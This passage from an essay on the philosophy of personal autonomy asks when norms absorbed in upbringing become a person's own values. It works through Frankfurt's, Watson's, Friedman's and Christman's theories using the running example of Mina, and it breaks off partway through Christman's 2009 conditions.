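# When social norms absorbed through upbringing become a person's own values

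## What it means for a value to be one's own

People take in rules of conduct from family, religion, class and culture long before they can judge them. A child learns whom to obey, what to be ashamed of and what she owes her relatives, and by the time she grows up many of these rules feel like her own convictions. Philosophers who study autonomy, or self-government, disagree about when such a rule really has become her own value and when it is still an imposition, even though it feels like hers. The question matters outside philosophy because respect for autonomy is one of the main reasons for letting adults make their own choices. A doctor or an official who wants to override a person's choice for her own good needs a stronger justification if the choice really is hers.

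Suppose Mina, an eldest child, turns down a good job abroad to look after her ageing parents. They raised her to believe that this is the eldest child's duty. Nobody threatens her, and she sincerely says that staying is the right thing to do. Is the value she acts on her own, or only her parents'?

### Norms and internalization

Mina's rule is a social norm, a shared rule of conduct that people in a group expect one another to follow. Family norms vary from place to place. The philosopher Lovett observes that England has much stricter rules than China against relatives pressing adult children about their relationships. Unlike laws, social norms can exist without anyone enforcing them, and when people do enforce them, the penalties are informal, such as gossip or ostracism. Social norms also differ from behaviour that is merely common. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri remarks that she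 brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, but would not ask for a salary that matched her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. On her account, a social norm rests on conditional preferences, meaning that people prefer to follow the rule provided that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same.

Such expectations are self-fulfilling. Each household in Mina's town takes in its old people partly because the neighbours do, which gives the neighbours a reason to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that norms can persist in this way despite being inefficient and even widely unpopular. A norm's presence in a community is therefore weak evidence that members value what the norm requires.

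Internalization is the process by which a person comes to follow a norm without outside pressure, treating it as a reason in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives a counterfactual test for the opposite case, which is whether the person would stop complying if the reward, punishment or social expectation were removed. If Mina stays because her uncles would otherwise cut her off, she is complying out of fear and will leave when they relent. If she stays because she stands to inherit the house, she has made a calculation. Calculation can also be less obvious. Bicchieri suggests asking a man who always tells the truth whether he would still do so among systematic liars. He may find that his honesty was always conditional, and Mina may find the same about her devotion if she imagines all her cousins emigrating.

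Habit is harder to tell apart from internalization, because a habit also survives the removal of rewards and penalties. But people who have internalized a norm respond emotionally when others violate it, according to *How we learn social norms*, and they tend to feel guilt when they violate it themselves. If Mina's oldest friend, also an eldest child, left her parents to fend for themselves and Mina felt nothing, habit would better explain why Mina stays. Much compliance fits none of these descriptions. Bicchieri rejects the common view that people conform either because they fear sanctions or because they have internalized the norm; often they respond automatically to cues in a situation, with no obvious incentive and no commitment to what the norm stands for.

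Internalizing a norm does not mean always obeying it. A diner can feel the pull of the 20% tip for its own sake and still keep the money. Psychologists often define internalization more broadly. *Investigating the impact of eating norms and collective autonomy support*, for example, defines it as the process by which people take norms from outside and "make them their own", after which they follow them autonomously. This makes an internalized norm the person's own by definition, which is the point the philosophers dispute. The narrower definition leaves open whether a norm that Mina follows without pressure is hers.

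Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, takes a person's values to be her most fundamental concerns, ends and policies, those whose success or failure makes her feel better or worse about herself. A value in this sense is more than a rule she follows. Care for her parents is one of Mina's values if she would think less of herself for leaving, even if nobody else thought less of her. It is then hers in the trivial sense that she has it, and the dispute is over whether it is hers in any stronger sense.

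### Autonomy and its two parts

Autonomy means self-government, or acting on motives and values that are one's own. Kant used the word for something narrower, the capacity of a rational will to give itself the moral law. The debate about people like Mina concerns personal autonomy, which can cover any part of a life, moral or not. Mill, a forerunner of this debate, wrote that someone whose desires are not his own has "no character, no more than a steam engine has a ..." (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*).

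Autonomy in this sense differs from freedom. Mina is free to go because she has the offer and the fare. According to John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), freedom concerns the ability to act, whereas autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic.

Christman divides the conditions of autonomy into two families, competence and authenticity. Competence covers rational thought, self-control and freedom from conditions such as debilitating illness and systematic self-deception. Authenticity concerns whether the desire or value is the person's own. Many theorists hold that a value is authentic if the person endorses it on reflection, for instance by having a higher-order desire (a desire about her own desires) in its favour. A person can meet either condition without the other. Mina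 might be lucid and disciplined but act on a value that somebody drilled into her, or she might be muddled and keep failing to live by a value that is entirely her own. Existentialists use "authenticity" to mean something closer to breaking away from the crowd.

One can ask whether a person is autonomous about a particular value or in her life as a whole. Christman's example is an addicted smoker who governs herself in general but is helpless about cigarettes. She has global autonomy but lacks local autonomy about smoking. Mina could likewise run her career, money and friendships by her own judgment and still not be autonomous about this one norm.

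Perhaps nobody attains ideal autonomy, but basic autonomy is the status that makes adults responsible for what they do, gives them equal political standing and protects them from paternalism. Christman argues that a plausible account of basic autonomy must grant it to most adults who are free of serious pathology and do not live under oppressive conditions. A test of whether a value is a person's own is therefore a bad one if nobody with a normal childhood could pass it.

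### The puzzle

Three claims, all plausible when taken singly, produce the problem.

- Origins: every value a person holds came to her from her society, either before she could choose it or by way of other values that came to her before she could choose them.
- Imposition: when a value comes to a person in that way, society has imposed it on her, and it is not her own.
- Ownership: some values are people's own.

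They cannot all be true. Origins and Imposition together imply that no value is anyone's own, which is what Ownership denies.

A person's values are hard to separate from their social origins. Copp argues that people who had never lived in a society would probably have no values at all. To value friendship, someone needs the concept of friendship, a stable policy of pursuing it, and self-esteem that depends on how she treats her friends. Copp doubts that people would develop any of these in a state of nature where need drove them from day to day, though he offers this as a generalization that allows exceptions, not as a necessary truth. An adult who reflects on what she learned as a child and chooses afresh still uses standards that came from somewhere. If Mina examines her duty to her parents in the light of loyalty and gratitude, she is using values that she learned in the same home. If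 a person's autonomy ultimately starts from something she never endorsed, it seems to start from something about which she is not autonomous. The Internet Encyclopedia calls this the ab initio problem.

Ownership is hard to give up because responsibility and protection from paternalism depend on it. Most objections therefore target Imposition, including Copp's. He imagines engineers who implant values in a robot's brain before switching it on. They manipulate nobody, because there is no agent until they have finished, and if the robot goes on to govern its life by those values, it may well be autonomous. He argues that raising a child is similar because it creates an agent, whereas a cult that reshapes an unwitting adult overrides an existing one. The argument does show that having had no choice about a value is not enough to make it alien. But it works best for the earliest years, and Copp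 qualifies it accordingly. Mina's parents kept teaching her after she was four, and by fourteen she was already an agent who could be overridden. Copp's reply also does not distinguish between people who emerge from equally normal childhoods with the same value but hold it in very different ways.

### How the theories divide

Theories of ownership differ over whether the past matters. On a structural theory, whether a value is a person's own depends only on how her attitudes fit together now. A historical theory adds a condition about how she acquired them. Suppose two women have the same attitudes today, but one grew up with them and the other got them from a hypnotist last week. A structural theorist must give the same verdict on both women, while a historical theorist can judge them differently.

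Structural theorists thus reject Imposition, holding that a value can come from anywhere and still be the person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that, on a strict version of this view, even an addict who cannot resist her craving is autonomous so long as she has no objection to it. Historical theorists keep a restricted form of Imposition, on which only some ways of acquiring a value disqualify it. They can explain what is wrong with the hypnotist's method, but they must also distinguish it from a strict upbringing in a way that still counts most adults' values as their own.

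The other main division is over whether a value's content affects whether it is a person's own. In procedural theories, only how the person holds the value or reflects on it matters, so the value can have any content. Substantive theories make certain values part of the test. Natalie Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, distinguishes strong from weak substantive theories. Strong theories rule out certain contents, so that nobody can autonomously prefer to be a slave. Weak theories rule out no content directly but require attitudes such as self-respect or a sense of one's own worth. This division is independent of the one about history. Harry Frankfurt's influential theory and Christman's are both procedural, but Frankfurt's is structural and Christman's is historical.

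Procedural theorists hold that social origin does not stop a value from being a person's own unless it has damaged her ability to reflect on that value in the right way. Weak substantive theorists hold that a value is imposed when an upbringing has deprived someone of her self-respect. Strong substantive theorists hold that it is imposed when the norm itself has the wrong content, such as her own subordination.

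Most writers since the 1970s have wanted a procedural test because it is content-neutral, meaning that it does not require an autonomous person to hold any particular values. The main argument for content-neutrality is that people can govern themselves and still choose badly. If only good choices counted as autonomous, calling a decision someone's own would mean only that it was good. Content-neutrality also keeps theorists from judging people's autonomy by their own ideals. As Stoljar explains, a preference for the religious or cultural norms someone was born into can be just as autonomous as a preference for rejecting them, and people who live by such norms remain protected from interference by those who disapprove. Lovett gives another reason to separate ownership from correctness. He argues that social norms can create moral obligations that people would not otherwise have. If he is right,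 Mina may really owe her parents this care because of where she lives, but whether the value she acts on is her own would still be a separate question.

The case against content-neutrality is based on people who have absorbed norms that demean them. Someone raised to think that her interests count for less than her husband's may reflect on this at length and endorse it. Her endorsement then seems to pass a procedural test, even though it may only show that her training succeeded. Defenders of such tests can reply that her reflection was probably defective, but that is a claim about her and may be false. It is also debatable how neutral procedural tests are, since reflection has its own norms, which a person might have reasons to reject. A theory that requires critical reflection, for example, would require a devout man to question his faith even if he thinks that doing so is a sin.

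Theorists who treat autonomy as a set of learned skills think upbringing imposes values when it stunts those skills. Relational theorists hold that people are socially formed and see no problem in this. They look for imposition in damaging social relations, which some of them regard as a cause of lost autonomy and others as part of what losing it is. Communitarians such as Michael Sandel reject the idea that society imposes values on a self, because they think no self exists before its values. Existentialists count values as imposed when a person merely drifts into them along with everyone else, but not when she takes them up for herself. Only incompatibilists directly threaten the claim that some of our values are our own, because they deny that people govern themselves when events beyond their control determine their motives. Anyone who agrees with them and also thinks that upbringing fully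 determines what we value has to conclude that none of our values are ours.

### Four versions of Mina

These theories' disagreements are easiest to see when people make the same outward choice. For example, four different women could write Mina's letter declining the job.

- Endorsing Mina has thought about the norm. She knows families that live otherwise, sees what staying will cost her, and stands by it.
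- Unsuspecting Mina also approves of the norm, but she would reject it if she saw how she came by it. Her parents taught it with a story about an aunt who moved away and whose mother died of grief. They made the story up.
- Deferential Mina defers to her father in everything. He says that the eldest stays, so she stays; had he told her to go, she would have gone with equal conviction.
- Unpractised Mina has never had the skills or the occasion to question the norm. Her school rewarded recitation, nobody at home asked what she thought, and she has never met an eldest child who left.

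A theorist who looks only at present approval cannot distinguish unsuspecting Mina from endorsing Mina. Deferential Mina is a problem for any content-neutral test because she may wholeheartedly approve of her own deference. It is also doubtful that the norm she has internalized is care for her parents rather than obedience to one of them. Unpractised Mina is perhaps the hardest of the four cases. She has neither endorsed the norm nor rejected it, which is much how most people relate to most of their values. A theorist who denies that her value is her own must explain why the same verdict does not apply to nearly everyone.

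## Frankfurt's test of higher-order endorsement

The best-known structural theory began as an account of what a person is. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that people differ from other animals more in the structure of their wills than in their powers of reasoning. Animals want things and make choices, and some may even deliberate, but as far as Frankfurt could tell, only human beings care which of their desires move them to act. This idea also provides a test of whether a desire is someone's own, and much of the later literature on autonomy consists of attempts to repair or replace that test.

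### How the model works

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. Frankfurt uses the term broadly: a person can have such a desire without feeling anything, without knowing she has it, or while sincerely denying it. Many of these desires never lead to action. Frankfurt calls the desire that does move a person to act her will. Mina wants to take the job and also wants to look after her parents. She turns the job down, so the desire to look after her parents is her will. A person's will may not match her intentions. Mina could have decided to go, packed, and then found at the station that her desire to look after her parents was stronger.

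A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. Mina's fiancé, whose own family expects children to leave at eighteen, might similarly wish that he felt the pull of filial duty, only to understand her, without wanting to move back in with his parents.

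Neither man wants to act differently. Frankfurt therefore needs a narrower notion, the second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. A person has a second-order volition, for example, when he wants his desire to concentrate on his work to prevail over his other desires.

Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults can sometimes be wanton. A wanton may be clever and deliberate about how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether he wants to act on his desires. Frankfurt denies that wantons are persons. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the paper call this a bit stipulative, which seems fair, but the test of ownership does not depend on whether wantons are persons.

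Frankfurt illustrates the model with three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the craving. The unwilling addict hates it, wants to act on his desire to abstain, and fails every time. He can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own" (quoted in Pomona College's course notes). The wanton addict has no view about his craving. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and wants the craving to move him. Frankfurt denies that the willing addict's will is free, since he would take the drug whatever he thought of the craving. As Scanlon explains, the craving that moves him merely happens to be one he approves of. Yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and is responsible for doing so. Sripada (2017) explains in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that neither the unwilling nor the willing addict controls what he does, but only the willing addict's action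 expresses his self. Comparing them is useful because it separates control from self-expression, which normally go together.

### Applying the test to a norm

An internalized norm gives a person a first-order desire to comply. By Frankfurt's test, the norm is her own if she wants that desire to move her. Endorsing Mina clearly passes. Her cousin Teo, another eldest child who stayed, fails because he hates the guilt that keeps him at home and has spent years trying to get rid of it. He is in roughly the same position as Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Unpractised Mina has never considered whether she wants the duty to move her, so she is a wanton about this one norm.

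Applying the test takes care because different desires can lead to the same act. Mina might want her reason for staying at home to be love for her parents, and be ashamed to find that she stays because she dreads being a bad daughter. In that case she endorses her care for her parents but not the norm.

Frankfurt comes close to describing deferential Mina in a footnote. He imagines a man who admires someone so much that he wants to share whatever desire moves that person, without knowing what it is. Frankfurt treats the case as non-standard and does not pursue it. But Mina defers to her father in much the same way, as does Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who is glad to serve her husband's wishes whatever they are. Once Mina's father tells her to stay, she wants to stay and wants that desire to move her, so she passes Frankfurt's test.

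### What makes the higher-order desire one's own?

The most famous objection to the model, from Watson's *Free Agency* (1975), is that second-order volitions are only more desires. If Mina is torn between going and staying, and we add her desire to act on duty, we have added another desire to the conflict without explaining why this one should count as Mina's own position. She might not care which of her second-order desires prevails, which would make her a wanton with respect to them. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question about that desire, so the series either never ends or stops arbitrarily.

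The objection is especially awkward for social norms. Mina's desire to be a dutiful daughter is supposed to make the duty her own, but she absorbed both from her parents during the same years.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He wrote that when a person identifies herself decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. Watson objected that if a decisive commitment just means refusing to consider still higher desires, it is arbitrary. If it means something more, he argued, then the commitment, rather than the hierarchy of desires, explains what makes a desire her own.

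Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, an essay from the late 1980s. Peeters (2016) explains its main analogy, with arithmetic, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Someone who has added up a column of figures can always check the sum again, but stopping is not arbitrary if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. In the same way, someone reflecting on her desires can stop when she finds no conflict and expects none. She then decides, and the decision makes the desire fully hers. She is wholehearted when she is undivided about which desire she wants to act on. A rejected desire may persist, as when Mina is wholehearted about staying but still looks up flights at night, but the conflict is now between that desire and her.

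The analogy explains how a person can stop without being arbitrary, but it may not explain why the result is hers. A pupil who has learned a faulty rule for carrying digits will get the same wrong total every time she checks, and each check will make her more confident. Repeated checks are reassuring only when they are to some degree independent, and a woman whose upbringing was thorough may be relying on it at every level. Frankfurt could answer that he is not trying to show that her values are correct. But the decision to stop also happens in her mind, so we can ask whether that decision is really hers.

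*The Faintest Passion* (1992) gives Frankfurt's next answer. A person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction is a state of her whole psychology in which she isn't restless about her condition, doesn't resist it and has no tendency to change it. Because satisfaction isn't another attitude, it doesn't raise that question again. Frankfurt added that her satisfaction must come from some appreciation of her own state of mind rather than from a failure to examine it.

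This stops the regress, but only by making identification much more passive. Peeters objects that this conflicts with Frankfurt's own picture of persons as active. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* (2022) also criticizes Frankfurt's approach for giving too little basis for recognizing passivity in people who cannot or will not engage in genuine self-interpretation. A person can also lack any tendency to change her life because she is exhausted or no longer believes it could change.

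Frankfurt (2004) seems to accept this consequence in his Tanner Lectures at Stanford, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*. He says that people make their attitudes their own by consenting to them, whether "with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation". This higher-order response need not be especially thoughtful or even entirely overt. In his view, we identify with what is in our own minds largely by default, and this is so familiar that we seldom notice it.

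That makes the test much easier to pass. On the 1971 model, unpractised Mina looked like a wanton about her duty, but on the 2004 version the duty may be her own by default, provided that she has at some point noticed the desire and let it stand. Rostbøll's *Freedom as Satisfaction* argues that Frankfurt's work contains several conceptions of freedom that cannot be reconciled, and Mina's change of status is at least a sign of tension in that work. The easier test does suit ordinary life better, since few adults have ever worked out which of their desires they want to act on. But we would also expect weary resignation from people who never had a realistic chance of living differently, and Frankfurt has to count the norms they have resigned themselves to as their own.

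The lectures also apply to people who cannot bring themselves to break a norm. Frankfurt uses "love" to mean an involuntary concern for something for its own sake. Someone can love a tradition as well as a person, and anything can cause that love. What she loves makes some options unthinkable, in that she cannot bring herself to choose them. If leaving is unthinkable for Mina, the reason may be what she cares about most, so the norm need not be as alien to her as the craving is to the unwilling addict. An outsider could easily confuse this inability with fear.

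Wholeheartedness may not always be worth having. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues this from cases in which being torn is good for the person. If Mina stays but still wants the career, she may at least see clearly what she gave up. This does not refute Frankfurt's account of ownership, but it weakens the case for treating inner harmony as the mark of self-government.

### Watson's alternative

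Watson thinks the source of a want matters, rather than its level. Wanting something is different from thinking it worth having. For example, a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath sees no good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say define a good and defensible life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. Together with her factual beliefs, these values lead to judgments about what to do, all things considered. He calls the considerations that produce these judgments her valuational system, and those that actually move her to act her motivational system. These systems can differ, and she is a free agent to the extent that she can act on her judgments.

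In an example that closely fits Mina, Watson describes someone who is reluctant to move away from his family and feels guilty at the thought, but whose reluctance comes only from acculturation, not from any present judgment about what he should do. Another person has learned to think that divorce is always wrong, and still recoils from it when he sees no justification for continuing his marriage. These feelings look like values because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they go against them. But Watson classes them with hunger and anger, since they persist whatever the person judges. If he is right, Mina's guilt at the thought of leaving is evidence that she has internalized the norm, but not that she values what it requires.

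Watson also answers the regress. Mina can step back from any particular value, but only by relying on others, and if she stepped back from all of them at once she would have nothing left to judge by. She also normally starts by asking whether to go, not which of her desires she would like to act on. If she judges that staying is best, she will also want to act on her desire to stay, so the second-order volition follows from the judgment and adds nothing to its authority.

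This is a better account of how people deliberate, but the problem about upbringing remains, because upbringing can shape judgments as much as feelings. Watson can distinguish a norm that survives in Mina merely as guilt from one that she would defend. He cannot tell, however, whether she defends it because she has seen its point or because she absorbed what she was taught. She cannot abandon all her values at once, but this shows only that she needs some values, not that the ones she has are her own. Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that the view was too rationalistic, since people sometimes throw themselves into things they do not judge best, with no hint of compulsion.

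### When upbringing shapes the higher level

In *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self*, Marilyn Friedman (1986) argued against the assumption that a higher-order attitude is more a person's own than a lower one. Parents and teachers train children's wants, but they also teach the ideals and standards of shame that a grown woman uses to decide which of her desires to approve. Upbringing may therefore shape the higher level more than the lower. Friedman describes a woman whose principles tell her that her place is at home, and who is miserable there. On Frankfurt's 1971 model, her frustration is external to her. Friedman suggests that it may be a more reliable guide to what she wants than her principles are. If Mina condemns her longing to leave as selfish, she may only be repeating the norm she was taught.

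Frankfurt can deny that the origin of the higher-order attitude matters, which is his official view. Or he can appeal to his later theory, which says that a person's principles are fully hers only if she is satisfied with them. The miserable woman is restless, so she is not satisfied with her principles. The later theory is a real improvement here, but it does not help with a woman whose training has left her with no misery to notice. It also does not help with a woman who blames herself for the misery and puts all her effort into being more content at home, because she wants to change herself and has no wish to change her principles.

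Lower-order desires can also be products of upbringing, so they are not automatically more authentic. Mina's longing for a job abroad may owe as much to a school that ranked its pupils by salary as her sense of duty owes to her parents. Friedman proposes that autonomy requires a person to integrate her principles and her motives, with each able to correct the other. Her objection establishes that a desire's rank alone does not give it a special claim to be one's own. It does not show that Mina's approval merely reflects her upbringing. To find that out, we would want to know whether anything could have led her to a different conclusion, and we may not be able to tell from her present attitudes.

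### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and his conscience torments him until he paddles off to report Jim. Two armed men looking for runaways ask whether his companion is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness.

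Huck endorses the norm and fails to live up to it, so a theory based on endorsement seems to count his sympathy for Jim as the alien force. In *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (1999) argue instead that Huck deserves credit for what he did because the motive was deeply his. On their view, how much praise or blame a person deserves depends on how well the motive fits with the rest of her personality, and no single part, such as her considered judgment, counts as the real self.

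Defenders of Frankfurt can reply that believing something to be right is different from wanting to act on it. In the Tanner Lectures he argues that someone who knows exactly what morality requires must still decide how much to care about it. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter giving Jim away, then tears it up and accepts that he will go to hell. He seems to want his friendship to move him, though he still thinks it wrong. The friendship would then be his own on Frankfurt's test, and the case would count against Watson's theory instead. The reply is less convincing for the scene with the armed men, because Huck set out wanting his conscience to prevail. Frankfurt could say that Huck was not wholehearted about either motive, but that would mean neither was fully his own, and most readers feel that one of them was.

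Perhaps readers feel that Huck's kindness comes from his true self because they approve of it. A boy raised by abolitionists might believe what they taught him, set out to help a fugitive, and then find himself betraying the man at the crucial moment. Few people would say that the betrayal came from his true self and that the belief in freedom was only his parents'. Yet both boys act against norms they were taught and believe. Arpaly and Schroeder can treat them differently if Huck's kindness runs through his whole life with Jim while the betrayal is out of character, but they would then have to accept that a betrayal that fitted a lifelong streak of contempt was the boy's own. Huck might also deserve praise for lying to protect Jim even if he wasn't governing himself when he did it.

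Peeters describes David Velleman's comparison of identification with the case of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who acknowledged only his love for his father and repressed his hatred. On Velleman's reading, the effort to keep the two apart made him ill. Frankfurt replied that identification, unlike repression, does not require hiding a desire from consciousness. The distinction is fair, but the case still gives a reason to take disowned desires seriously. If Mina writes the letter of refusal and for three weeks cannot bring herself to post it, her endorsement of the norm should not settle whether it is her own.

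### The hypnotist

Suppose that Mina had never cared much about filial duty and had already accepted the job. Overnight, a hypnotist gives her the sense of duty and the wish to act on it, and changes her other attitudes enough that none of them conflict with it. She wakes up, withdraws her acceptance and feels entirely at peace. Is the value her own?

Frankfurt thinks values absorbed through upbringing can become a person's own. In the lectures, he says that what counts is her present effort to define and manage herself, "not the story of how we came to be in the situation". He argues that people become responsible for their characters by identifying with what they find in themselves, whoever or whatever put it there, and rejects Aristotle's idea that they are responsible to the extent that they helped to cause their characters. Causes outside someone's control, or even blind chance, could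 produce the harmony that constitutes a free will. In a 2002 reply to John Martin Fischer, he accepted that someone who receives a whole new character from a manipulator is responsible for the choices that follow from it. He had set one limit in the 1970s, when he argued that a manipulator who keeps adjusting his victim's attitudes from moment to moment makes her a puppet, though she can act freely if he gives her a stable character and then stops interfering.

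There is a serious argument for this view. Nobody designs her life from scratch, and Mina's parents gave her a character without asking, much as the hypnotist did. If the value the hypnotist gave her isn't her own because she had no control over getting it, it is hard to explain how values from an ordinary childhood could be her own. Frankfurt can also say that the hypnotist did a terrible wrong to Mina, who went to bed planning to emigrate, even though the value she woke up with is now her own.

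Mina's friends might later find out about the hypnosis. If the value is hers, then undoing the hypnosis against her will would override her own values, and they would need as strong a justification as they would for removing the value from endorsing Mina. Many people would instead think that her friends were restoring her own values. Copp's distinction between creating an agent and overriding one supports this view, but Frankfurt cannot use it, since it depends on history. His test also implies that a hypnotist makes the value Mina's only by removing all her doubts and resistance. Likewise, a harsh upbringing that leaves a child resentful gives her a norm that is not fully her own, but one that also removes the resentment makes the norm fully hers.

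Alfred Mele's pairs of psychological twins, who have the same present attitudes but acquired them differently, challenge the same point. Frankfurt's position is consistent, and one can accept it to avoid having to sort good childhoods from bad. But it leaves him with little to say about Mina, who approves of her duty because she falsely believes that an aunt died of grief. On his view, if she learns the truth and rejects the norm, it stops being hers that day, but until then it is as much her own as anyone else's values are theirs. Christman thinks her likely reaction to the truth matters even before she learns it.

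## Christman's test of non-alienation from one's history

Christman first turned this idea into a test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He thought structural theories, including Friedman's proposal about integrating principles and motives, cannot rule out successful brainwashing. Brainwashers could give a woman principles and motives that support each other perfectly, and she might live coherently by them for the rest of her life. Christman therefore asked how she acquired a desire, and whether she would have tolerated the process if she had noticed it.

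### The 1991 conditions

By "desire" Christman meant any favourable attitude, values included. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection influenced her lack of resistance, or would have influenced it; and
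- her self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, says that a person attends to a desire's development by considering the reasoning or causes that led to it, at any level of detail she can grasp, as long as the description does not plainly conflict with the verifiable facts. She resists the process if she is moved to try to counteract it. Mina therefore cannot pass the test by reflecting on the false history she believes. Her parents made up a dead aunt, and if she would have resisted on seeing what they were doing, then by Christman's test her sense of duty is not her own, even while she is still perfectly content.

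Minimal rationality rules out only manifest inconsistencies. Mina's beliefs do not have to be true or well supported, so being wrong about the aunt does not by itself disqualify her. Christman kept the requirement weak because requiring good evidence would leave it unclear how much is enough, and requiring correct values would let other people override her choices in the name of her own freedom.

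Christman also has an answer to the regress that troubled Frankfurt. Mina's reflection only has to be free of drugs, emotional stress and anything else that clouds her ability to reflect. She does not have to approve of it by reflecting again at a higher level. Christman did not list forbidden ways to acquire a value because, he argued, for any way on the list, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her preferences like that. For example, a novice might enter a strict convent because its routines will change what she wants.

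### Mele's objections and Christman's reply

Mele objected that a good history is not enough to make a desire autonomous. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) recounts Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience the craving at first hand. She succeeds, but later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the desire at once. By then she can't. Alice never resisted the development of her desire and was clear-headed when she set out to produce it. Under Christman's 1991 conditions, the desire is therefore autonomous and, as Weimer points out, always will be. Mele thinks she is plainly not governing herself in continuing to have it.

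Mele therefore distinguishes between developing a desire autonomously, continuing to possess it autonomously, and being autonomous about its influence on what one does. He proposed that autonomous continued possession also requires that the person either can shed the desire or does not rationally judge that it would be best to shed it. This condition might matter for Endorsing Mina in ten years. Suppose that her parents are well, her brother has moved in with them, and she rationally judges that it would be best to drop her sense of duty. If she cannot drop it, she no longer possesses it autonomously, even if she developed it autonomously.

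The two philosophers also differed over inner conflict. Christman held that a sprinter who cannot help lunging forward at the gun is free, but would be unfree if her desire to run overpowered a desire to stop. Mele imagines that a shout at the starting line gives the sprinter a brief, weak desire not to run. Pranksters have shouted before, so she has a policy of ignoring them, and she runs. He does not see how such a brief, weak desire could thwart her autonomy. He seems right, and if so, Mina's habit of looking up flights at night does not show that her duty is alien to her.

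Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted his rationality condition to cover a person's present state as well as her reflection on the past. In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he extended the test to character traits and tendencies and admitted two remaining problems. One is that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant accidents can affect what someone would have done. The other is that people's feelings about a trait can differ from their feelings about how they got it. Christman says he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of his crotchety old teacher.

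The piano example is a problem for the 1991 test. Christman insisted then that autonomy depends on a person's attitude to the process that formed a trait. Whether someone is autonomous about being in love depends on what they think of how they came to be in love, not on what they think of the person they love. By that standard, a pianist who would have resisted her teacher's methods is not autonomous about her love of playing, which is hard to believe. In a later essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman shifts the emphasis to her attitude to the trait in light of its history, so she can think her upbringing too restrictive and still accept how she turned out. This is an improvement, because Mina might be furious about the invented aunt, confront her parents, and find that she still wants to look after them.

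### Benson's student

Paul Benson raised a different problem in 1991. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of an eighteen-year-old college student who excels in her work, has many friends and leads an active life, but regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body shape. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards, which tie her worth to her appearance. Benson argues that these standards are so deeply ingrained that she probably did not resist their development, and would not have resisted even if she had been aware of it. Her unhappiness does not show resistance, because she blames her looks rather than the standards.

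If Benson is right, Christman's test can detect indoctrination only when parents teach a norm so clumsily that they leave some resentment behind, which would show up as resistance. The problem affects even the example Christman uses to motivate his theory, a woman whose culture has taught her that women should aspire only to serve their husbands. She moves to a place with many opportunities and stays with an abusive husband who tells her she can leave whenever she likes. Christman says she is unfree because of how she acquired her values, but if her education worked, she may well look back on it with approval.

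In *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, Killmister defends Christman against this objection. She imagines Meredith, who decides to have breast implants after her much older partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. If Meredith has absorbed only a particular set of patriarchal norms, she can examine them against all her other beliefs and values. If she can reconcile them, Killmister thinks it plausible that the norms have become authentic for her. If indoctrination has instead produced all of Meredith's beliefs and values, we can either accept that they now make up her self, and so can in principle be autonomous, or look for a true self that existed before socialisation. Most of those who press Benson's objection do not believe in such a self.

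This is a good answer to anyone who says that the student's real self would rebel. But a critic can distrust the student's reflection without believing in a hidden self, because people learn some norms along with a way to dismiss doubts about them. A girl who has learned that only plain girls complain about beauty standards will take her own complaint as proof that she is plain. She still has her other values, but she cannot use them to question beauty standards. The critic is then making a claim about how well she can think about one subject, which may be true or false of her.

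Such a claim fits most naturally under Christman's condition against factors that inhibit reflection, but Killmister finds that condition not detailed enough to settle Meredith's case. Christman gives examples such as uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and a lack of minimal education. He also mentions manipulation, but does not explain what counts as manipulation, so we don't know whether Meredith was manipulated, or even which further facts about her to look for.

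### The 2009 conditions

Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* (2009) contains a revised test. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its five conditions, which concern a person's "basic organizing values and commitments" rather than every passing desire. A person is autonomous with respect to such a value if:

1. she is competent to form effective intentions to act on it, which takes social, bodily, emotional and cognitive abilities;
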